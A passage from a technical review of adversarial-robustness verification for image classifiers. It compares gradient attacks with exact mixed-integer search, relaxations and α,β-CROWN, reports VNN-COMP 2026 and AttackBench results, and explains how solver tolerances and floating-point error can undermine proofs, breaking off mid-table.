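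An exact method that runs out of time can give a weaker lower bound on the error than an attack does. On the network with an error of 4.38%, replacing Gurobi with the free solver GLPK gave a lower bound of 3.50% and an upper bound of 7.30%. PGD had already established a lower bound of 4.11%.

### Why the misses lie near the budget

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images for the four small MNIST networks by minimum adversarial distortion, in steps of 0.01. PGD almost always succeeded when the minimum was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached the budget.

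PGD succeeds when it starts in an adversarial example's basin of attraction, the set of points from which the gradient leads to that example. In the one-ReLU network used earlier, the original input is 0.5, the nearest tie is at 0.3, and the gradient leads to that tie from any point below 0.4. With a budget of 0.35, PGD starts between 0.15 and 0.85, and 36% of that range lies below 0.4. With a budget of 0.21, just above the minimum of 0.2, the range is 0.29 to 0.71 and the share drops to 26%.

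This analysis used one random start per image, so it shows how often a single run fails, not how often a careful attacker would. If one start succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent starts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 26%, ten starts all fail about 5% of the time. But if the basin fills one ten-thousandth of the region, 500 starts all fail 95% of the time. Restarts therefore remove some misses, but how many depends on the basins' sizes, which nobody knows in advance.

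### Stronger attacks on the same networks

The best test of this is in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked all 10,000 test images with AutoAttack and two improved versions of PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps. They then applied α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that runs branch and bound on GPUs, to the images on which every attack had failed.

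Two of the eight networks are the CIFAR-10 networks in the table above. On the small convolutional network, the attacks succeeded on 1,071 correctly classified images, and the verifier proved the other 5,015 robust. The adversarial error is therefore 49.85%, and the attacks found all of it, while the earlier PGD attack had found 48.23%. On the residual network, the attacks found an error of 77.56%, with one image undecided, compared with the 77.29% that exact search had found within its time limit. So almost the whole gap on these two networks came from a weak attack.

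Both of those networks had training that makes them easy to verify. The other six, most of them adversarially trained, are harder:

| Network | Budget | Attacks succeed | Verifier proves robust | Neither | Later shown vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 0.3 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 |
| B (MNIST) | 0.3 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 32 |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 |
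| D (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 6 |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 26 |

The last column shows results for BaB-Attack, the paper's own method, which searches over the on/off patterns of the ReLUs. It collects failed attack points that came close to changing the label, picks a promising one and finds the ReLUs that are on for some points in the collection and off for others. It then fixes all the other ReLUs and uses a mixed-integer solver to find the best pattern for the ones that differ. In parallel, it explores the branch-and-bound tree from the top, following the branches with the lowest bounds on the margin. On network B, the top-down search alone found 6 adversarial examples. Adding the search around failed attack points raised this to 31, so a point where gradient descent is stuck can evidently be a few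 ReLU switches away from an adversarial example.

Zhang and colleagues ran six more input-space attacks on the images in the "neither" column, including a version of AutoAttack that uses more computation. The most successful, a random search called Square, found only 4 adversarial examples on network A, 3 on B and none on the rest.

Proven misses make up at most 1.4% of the known vulnerable images on any of the six networks, but the true share could be higher. If every image in the "neither" column of network E were vulnerable, the attacks would have missed 31%.

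*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods for provable robustness, also finds little difference between strong attacks and systematic search. AutoAttack was about as strong as PGD combined with a branch-and-bound attack, though the combination was slightly stronger on networks trained for certification.

### Missed or undecided

Papers since then usually report both a network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the accuracy that a verifier certifies. The first is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes, and the second is a lower bound. The gap between them contains both vulnerable images that the attack missed and robust images that the verifier could not certify.

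Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give both numbers for seven-layer convolutional networks. Their training method makes a network imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" while keeping its interval-arithmetic bounds tight. In terms of adversarial error, AutoAttack and α,β-CROWN give these bounds:

| Dataset | Budget | Lower bound (AutoAttack) | Upper bound (verifier) |
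|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.45% | 1.47% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 5.36% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 31.61% | 34.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 63.31% | 64.16% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 1/255 | 68.86% | 71.81% |

AutoAttack could have missed at most 0.02% of the images in the first row and 3.31% in the third. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, it could have missed at most 0.66%, whereas PGD missed 3.1% and 4.4% on the two older networks. The networks differ, but the improvement fits what Zhang and colleagues found.

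On the MNIST teacher for a budget of 0.1, AutoAttack gives an adversarial error of 1.03%, slightly lower than the student's. The verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, so Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero. The gap of almost 99 points between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is therefore not evidence that AutoAttack missed any vulnerable inputs.

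Smaller gaps between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can also leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST had 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.80% certified accuracy, while Melis and colleagues' method had 68.38% and 65.20%. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, and the second range lies inside the first, so either network could be the more robust.

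*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) tested the first 100 test images on each of six networks that are hard to verify. With 2,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN neither found an adversarial example nor proved robustness in 278 of the 600 cases. A hybrid method, which encodes only the most important ReLUs exactly, left 65 undecided. It attempted no new attacks, so the other 213 were proven robust. The attack had therefore missed nothing in about three quarters of the cases that α,β-CROWN left undecided.

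Comparing Zhang and colleagues' counts with those of Tjeng and colleagues shows how many of the images on which the original solver timed out were vulnerable. On the small CIFAR-10 network, only one of 36 was vulnerable, while on the residual network at least 27 of 31 were. Counting undecided images as either robust or missed attacks could therefore be badly wrong, so they need a separate column.

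### Networks that hinder gradient search

The networks discussed so far had no defence against attacks beyond their training. The obfuscated gradients described earlier are a deliberate form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not help to find adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues note that a network can also learn to mask its gradients during training by making them point the wrong way.

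A one-input example shows how it works. Let the margin be

$$0.4 - 6\max(0,\, x - 0.6) - 6\max(0,\, 0.4 - x),$$

and start at $x = 0.5$. Between 0.4 and 0.6 both ReLUs are off, so the margin is constant and its gradient is zero. PGD started at the original input never moves, whatever the budget. With a budget of 0.2, a random start lands in the flat region half the time and gets stuck there too. A mixed-integer solver doesn't use this gradient. It tries the branch in which the first ReLU is on, where the label changes once $6(x - 0.6) \geq 0.4$, and finds the tie at $x = 0.667$. The other side gives the same distance. The minimum adversarial distortion is therefore 0.167, and the flat region has added nothing to the network's robustness beyond what that number already includes.

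*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss of a recent defence and found a spiky surface with many local minima. Switching off the defence's randomness made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum. Plots and similar tests can reveal gradient masking but can't rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) built a defence that would pass the usual checklist of five warning signs even though its apparent robustness came mainly from gradient masking.

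Tjeng and colleagues suggested that one could make a network look robust to PGD by placing as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers. For each of ten random inputs per network, they chose a random change that moved every coordinate by at least 98% of the budget. They trained the network to misclassify the resulting point by a small margin and to correctly classify everything PGD found nearby. To keep the network correct on points from earlier attacks, they trained it on the PGD points from the last 300 rounds together.

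One study planted 260 adversarial examples in 26 networks. For 206 of the 260 inputs, neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps found any adversarial example. In ten of the networks, the attacks failed on all ten inputs, so they measured an adversarial error of 0% when the true error on those inputs was 100%. The misclassified regions are tiny. In one network with 25 inputs and a budget of 0.5, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 from the decision boundary.

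A complete verifier would find these examples given enough time, but Zhou and colleagues allowed 100 seconds, and most of the searches failed. On the plain convolutional ReLU networks, no verifier found more than 4% of the hidden examples, but none wrongly declared those inputs robust. Unfinished searches left the inputs undecided, whereas a test based only on attacks would have counted all of them as robust. On some other architectures, software bugs did produce false proofs.

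Exact search also needs a fixed network. A defence that draws new random numbers for every input has no single decision function to encode, so one must either fix the random numbers and certify that version, or state the guarantee in terms of probabilities.

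## Networks too large to solve exactly

When an exact search would take too long, a relaxation can still give a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, and an attack can give an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds is often wide.

### Two intervals that look the same

A relaxation gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, namely the largest radius $r$ at which the minimum margin over the relaxation is still positive. Bisection on $r$ finds this bound without branching.

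In the one-ReLU network used earlier, the starting input is 0.5 and a gradient attack finds a tie at a distance of 0.4. For radii between 0.1 and 0.4, the lowest relaxed margin is the smaller of $0.4 - r$ and $1 - 5r$, which stays positive until $r = 0.2$. The size of the smallest adversarial perturbation is therefore between 0.2 and 0.4.

Now take a network with two ReLUs that receive the same weighted sum, $y_1 = y_2 = \max(0, x - 0.5)$, and let the margin be $0.4 + 3y_1 - 4y_2$. The two outputs are always equal, so the margin is really $0.4 - \max(0, x - 0.5)$. It reaches zero at $x = 0.9$, and an attack that starts slightly to the right of 0.5 finds this tie. But the relaxation treats the two ReLUs separately. At $x = 0.5$ it lets each output be anything from 0 to $r/2$, so it can set $y_1 = 0$ and $y_2 = r/2$. The relaxed margin is then $0.4 - 2r$, which reaches zero at $r = 0.2$. The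 interval is again 0.2 to 0.4:

| Network | Lower bound from the relaxation | True minimum | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two ReLUs | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When a network is too large to solve exactly, an attack can give an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and a relaxation can give a lower bound. The interval between them may be wide because the attack missed a closer adversarial example, because the relaxation is loose, or both. Its width doesn't show which, so narrowing the interval requires finding a closer example or proving a larger lower bound.

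### How wide the intervals are

Tjeng and colleagues compared the lower bounds from several relaxations with the proven minimum on 100 MNIST images and a few small networks. Under L∞, the best lower bound was on average less than half the true minimum, and the gap grew with the network's depth. They note that a network robust to changes of 0.1 could be verified only up to 0.05.

On larger networks the true minimum is unknown, so researchers can only compare the lower bound with the distance an attack finds. Salman, Yang and colleagues made this comparison in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks with normal or PGD training, the distance PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound. For MNIST networks trained to suit a linear relaxation, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10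 it was between 1.5 and 2 for every kind of training.

Salman and colleagues also tested whether a better solver would narrow the gap. The fast methods replace each unstable ReLU with one line above its graph and one below, and pass these through the network layer by layer. The alternative is to use the full triangle for every ReLU and solve linear programmes to bound every unit, which gives the tightest bounds possible when each ReLU is relaxed separately. This took more than 22 CPU-years but improved the lower bounds only slightly. They also proved that the corresponding dual methods have the same limit. The looseness therefore comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, as in the two-ReLU network, and a faster or more accurate linear-programming solver will not remove it.

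The same work gives adversarial errors for an MNIST architecture with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact search is MIPVerify with an hour per image:

| Training | Budget | PGD | Exact search: lower bound | Exact search: upper bound | Upper bound from the best triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% |
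| Normal | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37% | 94.04% | 97.95% |
| PGD examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% |
| Linear relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| Linear relaxation | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 36.33% | 37.50% |
| Linear relaxation | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% |
| Linear relaxation | 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.17% | 83.62% |

The exact search finished in the last four rows, so we can see how far off the relaxation and PGD each were. At a budget of 0.1, the relaxation was off by 2.8 percentage points and PGD by 1.1. At 0.3, the relaxation was off by 0.3 points and PGD by 2.6. Either method can have the larger error, even with the same architecture and the same kind of training.

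For the normally trained network, most of the gap probably comes from the relaxation, since good attacks on small networks usually overshoot the proven minimum by 20% or less. But this is a guess about the cases the solver could not finish, and those may be different.

### Semidefinite bounds

A tighter relaxation has to take account of how units depend on each other. Semidefinite relaxations do this by adding a variable for every product of two units. They start from an exact description of the ReLU,

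$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq z, \qquad y\,(y - z) = 0,$$

in which the last equation forces $y$ to equal either 0 or $z$. Collect all the units in a vector $v$. The matrix of products, $P = (1, v)^\top (1, v)$, then contains every term in these equations. Requiring $P$ to have exactly this form is as hard as the original problem, so the relaxation only requires it to be positive semidefinite, meaning that $w P w^\top \geq 0$ for every row vector $w$. A solver can handle that condition, but the matrix grows with the square of the number of units.

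Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, reduced the cost in two ways. Earlier versions solved a separate problem for each wrong class, whereas theirs adds one variable per wrong class and covers them all at once. They also removed units that are always on, by substituting their linear formulas into later layers. The table compares the result with the fastest earlier semidefinite method they tested:

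| Network | L∞ budget | New method: proven robust | New method: time per image | Earlier method: proven robust | Earlier method: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine layers of 100 | 0.026 | 25 of 96 | 5,896 s | 41 of 96 | 559 s |
| MNIST, nine layers of 200 | 0.015 | 71 of 100 | 5,054 s | 56 of 100 | 906 s |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), fully connected | 0.001 | 121 of 139 | 2,091 s | not run in full | 72,136 s (one image) |

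The gain is clear with 100 classes, but on the smaller MNIST network the new method was slower and proved less. It needs over an hour and a half per image for a network with fewer than a thousand hidden units, and an image that it fails to certify may still be robust. Boyer and colleagues suggest using the relaxation inside branch and bound, which would make the method complete. They expect the relaxation to take less computation further down the tree, where more units are stable.

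### Unstable ReLUs and the cost of a proof

The first three rows of the adversarial-error table are for one network with 200 hidden units. As the budget rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the share of images that the solver leaves undecided rises from 3.3% to 40.7%, because a larger budget makes more of the ReLUs unstable.

By contrast, the largest network in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments was a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 units, and at a budget of 8/255 the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images. Training for provable robustness tends to produce ReLUs that stay on or stay off for every perturbation within the budget, and 100,000 of those slow the search far less than a few hundred unstable ones.

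That training reduced the residual network's accuracy. The network misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered test images, which therefore needed no search. The search left 31 images undecided, or 1.1% of the roughly 2,700 that the network classified correctly. This is a real success for exact search, but on a very inaccurate classifier.

One can also change the number of unstable ReLUs without changing what the network computes. Suppose a unit is always on and outputs $z$. For any constant $c$,

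$$z = c + \max(0, z - c) - \max(0, c - z),$$

so two ReLUs can replace it. If $c$ lies inside the range of $z$, both are unstable. Every input keeps its scores and its minimum adversarial distortion, but the search has more to branch on. ReluSplitter, a tool for building test problems, makes networks harder to verify by destabilising stable units while preserving the function.

Unstable units also limit attempts to share work between images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to verify the regions around several inputs together. If the inputs are badly chosen, the combined region has so many more unstable units that the analysis takes longer than verifying each input separately.

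### Branch and bound on graphics processors

A mixed-integer solver spends most of its time solving linear programmes, which are hard to run efficiently on a graphics processor (GPU). The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, mostly replaces them with bound propagation, which consists of matrix multiplications and can process many branches at once.

Bound propagation works backwards from the margin, layer by layer. It replaces each ReLU output with a linear bound in terms of the ReLU's input, until the margin has a linear lower bound in terms of the pixels. A simple formula gives the minimum of this linear bound over an L∞ region, as with the linear classifier at the start.

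The α in the name is the slope of the line below an unstable ReLU. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, and the verifier uses gradient ascent to find slopes that give a high bound. The two-ReLU network shows how much this matters. Write $t = x - 0.5$, so that $t$ lies between $-r$ and $r$. Using $y_1 \geq \alpha t$ and $y_2 \leq (t + r)/2$ gives

$$\text{margin} \geq 0.4 + (3\alpha - 2)\,t - 2r.$$

This proves robustness only up to a radius of 0.1 with α = 0, and up to 0.133 with α = 1. With α = ⅔, the term in $t$ vanishes and the proven radius rises to 0.2, the same as the linear programme gives.

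Branching on the second ReLU closes the remaining gap. If it is off, $y_2 = 0$ and the margin is at least 0.4. If it is on, $y_2 = t$, and α = 1 gives a margin of at least $0.4 - t$. Together, the two branches prove that no adversarial example is closer than 0.4, the true minimum distance.

The β handles the conditions that branching adds. Suppose the verifier had split on the first ReLU instead. In the "on" branch, $y_1 = t$ and the lower bound is $0.4 + t - 2r$. Its minimum over the whole region is $0.4 - 3r$, at $t = -r$, but that point is outside the branch because the first ReLU is off there. The verifier therefore subtracts $\beta t$ for some $\beta \geq 0$. Inside the branch, $t$ is not negative, so the subtraction can only lower the expression, and the bound stays valid. Outside the branch, the subtraction raises the low values that were weakening the bound. With $\beta = 1$, the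 bound improves to $0.4 - 2r$.

Later versions also add cutting planes, which can be derived from closed branches. If no adversarial example exists with unit 3 on and unit 7 off, then every remaining solution satisfies $a_3 \leq a_7$, and the verifier can use this inequality in other parts of the tree. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses the mixed-integer programme of Tjeng and colleagues, with tighter bounds on each unit.

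### Growing a region outward

α,β-CROWN answers a yes/no question about a fixed region, so finding a minimum distance takes repeated runs. GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis published in 2019, searches for the minimum directly. It starts in the flat-sided region that contains the input, where the network is linear, and computes the distance from the input to each side of that region and to the decision boundary inside it. It then goes to the nearest of these. If that is the decision boundary, the search is over. Otherwise it crosses into the neighbouring region, adds that region's sides and boundary to the list, and repeats.

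On the one-ReLU network, the starting region covers all inputs above 0.4. Its side is 0.1 from the input, and its decision boundary, at 0.9, is 0.4 from the input. GeoCert crosses the side and finds another decision boundary at 0.3, a distance of 0.2. This boundary is now the nearest item on the list, so its distance is the minimum. If the search stops early, the distance reached is a proven lower bound, because the method has already examined everything closer. But with hundreds of pixels and many unstable ReLUs, there can be far too many regions within the minimum distance to visit.

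### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a required property of the output and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives results for thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months using mostly the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, came second with 3,108.

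The organisers also ran SuperSimple, a baseline that tries PGD and then bound propagation without any branching. It solved 1,551, a little under half. Some of the results:

| Networks | Parameters | Mean time limit | Problems | α,β-CROWN solved | SuperSimple solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% | none |
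| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 30 s | 180 | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet residual | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| VGG-16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 100% | none |

All 18 problems for VGG-16, the largest network, were solved. Some of them allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves nearly all of the network's ReLUs stable. The transformers were among the hardest networks to solve, although they are among the smallest, with only two or three layers. They contain products and a softmax, so α,β-CROWN has to bound and branch on curved functions as well as ReLUs.

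These percentages are not shares of a full test set. The people who proposed the residual network and transformer problems had removed images that simple bound propagation could already verify, and for the transformers they had also removed images on which PGD succeeded.

That second filter makes one result hard to interpret. A tool called ACT reported all 200 transformer problems as robust, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues note that this set may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because few of its problems have a known adversarial example. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere for incorrect answers or missing examples. Until someone checks the other 77 proofs, α,β-CROWN's 61.5% is the safer figure.

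The competition report gives results on whole test sets for six recent networks trained for provable robustness, with 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5%. It timed out on 14.3% of images for a wide CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 2/255, but on only 1.3% for the networks trained for 8/255. A larger budget normally makes verification harder, so training for 8/255 must have made these networks much easier to verify. They also classify only about 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85% for the wide network at 2/255.

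### Minimum distances and models in use

All of these competition problems have fixed regions. Finding a minimum distance also requires proving that no adversarial example exists at distances just below it, which is harder, so the networks with proven minima are much smaller. The largest in UG100, Marro and Lombardi's dataset, has about 80,000 parameters, and Yuan and colleagues tested their programmes in 2026 on networks with only 160 hidden units.

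VGG-16 has about 1,700 times as many parameters as the largest UG100 network, and ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 300 times as many. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about two million times as many. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to solve exactly, as the competition shows, but there is no sign that exact minima will soon be computable for models of this size.

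Counting changed pixels is a partial exception, because the distance is always a whole number. If no change of three pixels works and an example changes four, the minimum is exactly four. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier for this case, which chooses which sets of pixels to examine together. With a limit of 30 minutes for most networks, it verified 99.8% of the candidate problems at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five, so the method must rule out many sets at once. For the largest network tested, verification was feasible only at three pixels.

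### Ranking attacks without proven minima

Since nobody can compute the minimum for most models, AttackBench compares each attack with the smallest distances that any attack in the benchmark found. To make the comparison fair, Cinà and colleagues give every attack the same limit on queries to the model and record the closest adversarial example it finds, even if the attack would have returned a later, worse one.

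The score compares areas under curves. For each attack, plot the model's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner and so leaves a smaller area $A$ beneath it. Let $A^*$ be the area for the best distances from all the attacks combined, $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which that combined curve reaches zero, and $\rho$ the accuracy on unaltered images. The score on one model is

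$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*},$$

and the final ranking averages this over several models. An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 100%. One that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0%.

The area up to $\varepsilon_0$ is simply the average distance, if we count a misclassified image as 0 and any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ as $\varepsilon_0$. This makes it easy to work out an example with three images and two attacks:

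| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Score against the best attack | Score against the true minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | | |
| Attack A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% | 40% |
| Attack B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 70% | 20% |

Attack A gets a perfect score even though each distance it finds is twice the minimum. The ranking is right, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the scores that A cannot be improved.

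Cinà and colleagues call the combined result an "empirical lower bound", but in the terms used here it is an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, like the result of any attack. Combining 102 implementations makes it a good bound, but those implementations cover only 20 different attacks, all of which rely on gradients. If a model's gradients mislead all 20, the combined result will be too large and the scores will not show it. When a new attack finds smaller distances, AttackBench recalculates the older scores, so a score of 100% can later fall without any change to the attack or the model.

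On small networks, one could replace the reference with the proven minima in UG100 and calculate the same score against the truth.

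## Rounding error, solver tolerance and the deployed program

A proven minimum describes a mathematical function, but computers carry out both the proof and the classification in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits. The ideal guarantee, that no closer adversarial example exists, is about the exact network, which is the function that the weights define, computed without rounding. The solver's model is the mixed-integer programme as the solver handles it, with rounded numbers and small permitted constraint violations, so the solver can get the guarantee slightly wrong. The deployed program is the software that classifies images. It also rounds, usually more coarsely than the solver, so it can behave slightly differently from the network that the proof describes.

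Solvers mostly use double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, while image classifiers often run in single precision, which keeps about seven. Because of rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In an example from Gurobi, double precision rounds $10^{10} + 10^{-7}$ to exactly $10^{10}$, so subtracting $10^{10}$ afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it before adding $10^{-7}$ gives $10^{-7}$. Each unit of a neural network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and different software adds them in different orders.

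### What the solver accepts as satisfied

Because of rounding, a solver cannot insist that a solution satisfies every constraint exactly. It accepts small violations, up to limits called tolerances. These are the defaults in Gurobi, according to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* and Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*:

| Tolerance | What the solver accepts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | A constraint violated by up to this amount | $10^{-6}$ |
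| Integrality | A yes/no variable this far from 0 or 1 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Relative gap | Upper and lower bounds that differ by this fraction of the upper bound | $10^{-4}$ |
| Absolute gap | Upper and lower bounds that differ by this amount | $10^{-10}$ |

(The first two figures come from the documentation for version 13.0, and the last two from a slightly older one. Gurobi (2026) released version 14.0 in November.)

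The gap tolerances are the easiest to interpret. For the MNIST "7" whose nearest "9" is 0.0461 away, a relative gap of $10^{-4}$ allows the lower bound to be about 0.000005 below the upper bound. Under L2 the programme minimises the squared distance, so the same tolerance allows only about half as much relative error in the distance. A user can set the gap to zero, but Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* advises against it, because closing the last of the gap takes a lot of time and finite precision can interfere.

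The feasibility tolerance changes the problem being solved. In the one-ReLU network used throughout, the margin is $5x - 1.5$ when the ReLU is on, and the starting input is 0.5. The programme requires the margin to be at most zero. If the solver accepts any margin up to $t$, the condition becomes $5x \leq 1.5 + t$, the nearest solution moves from $x = 0.3$ to $x = 0.3 + t/5$, and the reported distance falls from 0.2 to $0.2 - t/5$. With the default $t = 10^{-6}$, this is 0.1999998. In general, the error is about $t$ divided by the rate at which the margin falls with distance near the decision boundary.

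The tolerance applies separately to each constraint. If the solver also uses it on the distance constraint, on $z = 0.4 - x$ and on the ReLU constraint $y \leq z$, the output $y$ can be $2t$ too high. This lowers the margin by $12t$, and the reported distance can fall as far as $0.2 - 3.6t$. In a deep network, later weights multiply the excess from each early unit, so the total may be much larger than any single violation, but it may also be zero. Gurobi calls slightly infeasible solutions a "gray zone" that the solver may accept but does not deliberately search.

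A flat margin makes these errors serious because the tolerance is absolute. Dividing both scores of the one-ReLU network by 100,000 changes no decision and no true distance, but it reduces the margin's slope from 5 to 0.00005. The same tolerance of $10^{-6}$ on the margin then reduces the reported distance by 0.02, a tenth of its value. If we divide the scores by a million, the margin at the starting input is only $4 \times 10^{-7}$, which is within the tolerance, so the solver can accept the unaltered input as an adversarial example at distance zero.

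Tightening the tolerances is of limited help. Gurobi's feasibility and integrality tolerances cannot be set below $10^{-9}$, according to Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol* and *IntFeasTol*, and very tight settings can slow the search. Gurobi's *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues* says that changing tolerances generally doesn't help with numerical trouble and recommends rewriting the optimisation programme instead. For a network with tiny scores, this could just mean multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant.

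### When "off" is slightly on

The integrality tolerance can cause larger errors than the feasibility tolerance if the bounds on a ReLU's input are loose. The encoding forces the output of an "off" unit to zero through the constraint $y \leq u\,a$, where $u$ is the upper bound on the input and $a = 0$. But the solver also accepts $a = 0.00001$ as zero, which allows $y$ to be as large as $0.00001\,u$.

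With the correct bound $u = 0.4$, the unit in the one-ReLU network can output at most 0.000004 when it should be off. If a single constant $M = 10{,}000$ replaces both bounds as a precaution, the output $y$ can reach 0.1 at the starting input instead of 0. The margin in the solver's model is then $0.9 - 0.5 - 6 \times 0.1 = -0.2$, so the solver can report the starting input as misclassified. In exact arithmetic, both encodings have the same minimum of 0.2.

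Gurobi's documentation gives an example of the same effect with a constant of a million, where a yes/no variable of 0.0000099999 allows a value of 9.999. Replacing the million with a thousand reduces that value to about 0.01. The bounds that Tjeng and colleagues compute for each unit therefore improve accuracy as well as speed. If no good bound is available, Gurobi also offers "indicator constraints", which directly require $y = 0$ when $a = 0$. They may give more accurate solutions but often take longer.

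### False examples and false bounds

All the errors described so far make the solver accept solutions it should reject. The result is a false adversarial example, which anyone can detect by running the network on the image. If the label does not change, the reported distance is not yet an upper bound. Even a correct solution may keep its label, because it is only a tie between two labels. One then has to move the image slightly further in the same direction and run the network again. Once the deployed program gives a different label, the distance to that image is an upper bound for that program, even if the solver's calculations were all wrong.

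A false lower bound is much harder to detect. A lower bound means that every image within some distance of the original keeps its label, and running the network on individual images, even a million of them, tests only those images. To show that the bound is false, someone has to find an adversarial example that the solver missed, and the proof was meant to make that search unnecessary.

A lower bound is wrong when the solver closes a branch that contains a closer example. This can happen if rounding makes the bounds $l$ and $u$ slightly too narrow, if the solver overestimates the minimum of the branch's linear programme, or if it wrongly concludes that this programme has no solution. Gurobi's documentation shows how the last error can arise. The constraints $x + 10^8 y = -1$, $x \geq 0$ and $y \geq 0$ contradict each other. One algorithm may arrive at $x = -1$ and report them as infeasible,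 while another may arrive at $y = -10^{-8}$, within the tolerance, and report them as feasible.

In a larger demonstration, Gurobi randomly changed the units of the variables in a linear programme with 975 constraints, which leaves the problem mathematically equivalent. With scaling factors of up to $10^7$, the solver still found the same optimum, but it needed 16,200 iterations instead of 1,022 and warned of large violations. With factors of up to $10^8$, it stopped almost at once and reported the problem as "infeasible or unbounded", although the original problem has an optimal solution. In a branch-and-bound search, such an answer could wrongly rule out a whole region of inputs.

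Those factors are extreme, and a well-scaled network programme should be far from this kind of failure, but the solver does not prove that it is. In an older manual, Gurobi acknowledges that it cannot prove mathematically that the solution it returns to a mixed-integer problem is truly optimal.

### Audits of verifiers against running programs

The best-known test of whether deployed programs respect such proofs is by Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They used MIPVerify with Gurobi to certify small convolutional networks, trained for robustness, at L∞ budgets of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They then looked for images within the budget that the running network labelled differently. Each network ran in five versions, all part of the PyTorch software library, which differ only in how they calculate convolutions. With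 32 starting images per dataset, this gave 320 cases, and in 82 of them Jia and Rinard found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out:

| How the program computes convolutions | MNIST: claims contradicted (of 32) | CIFAR-10: claims contradicted (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
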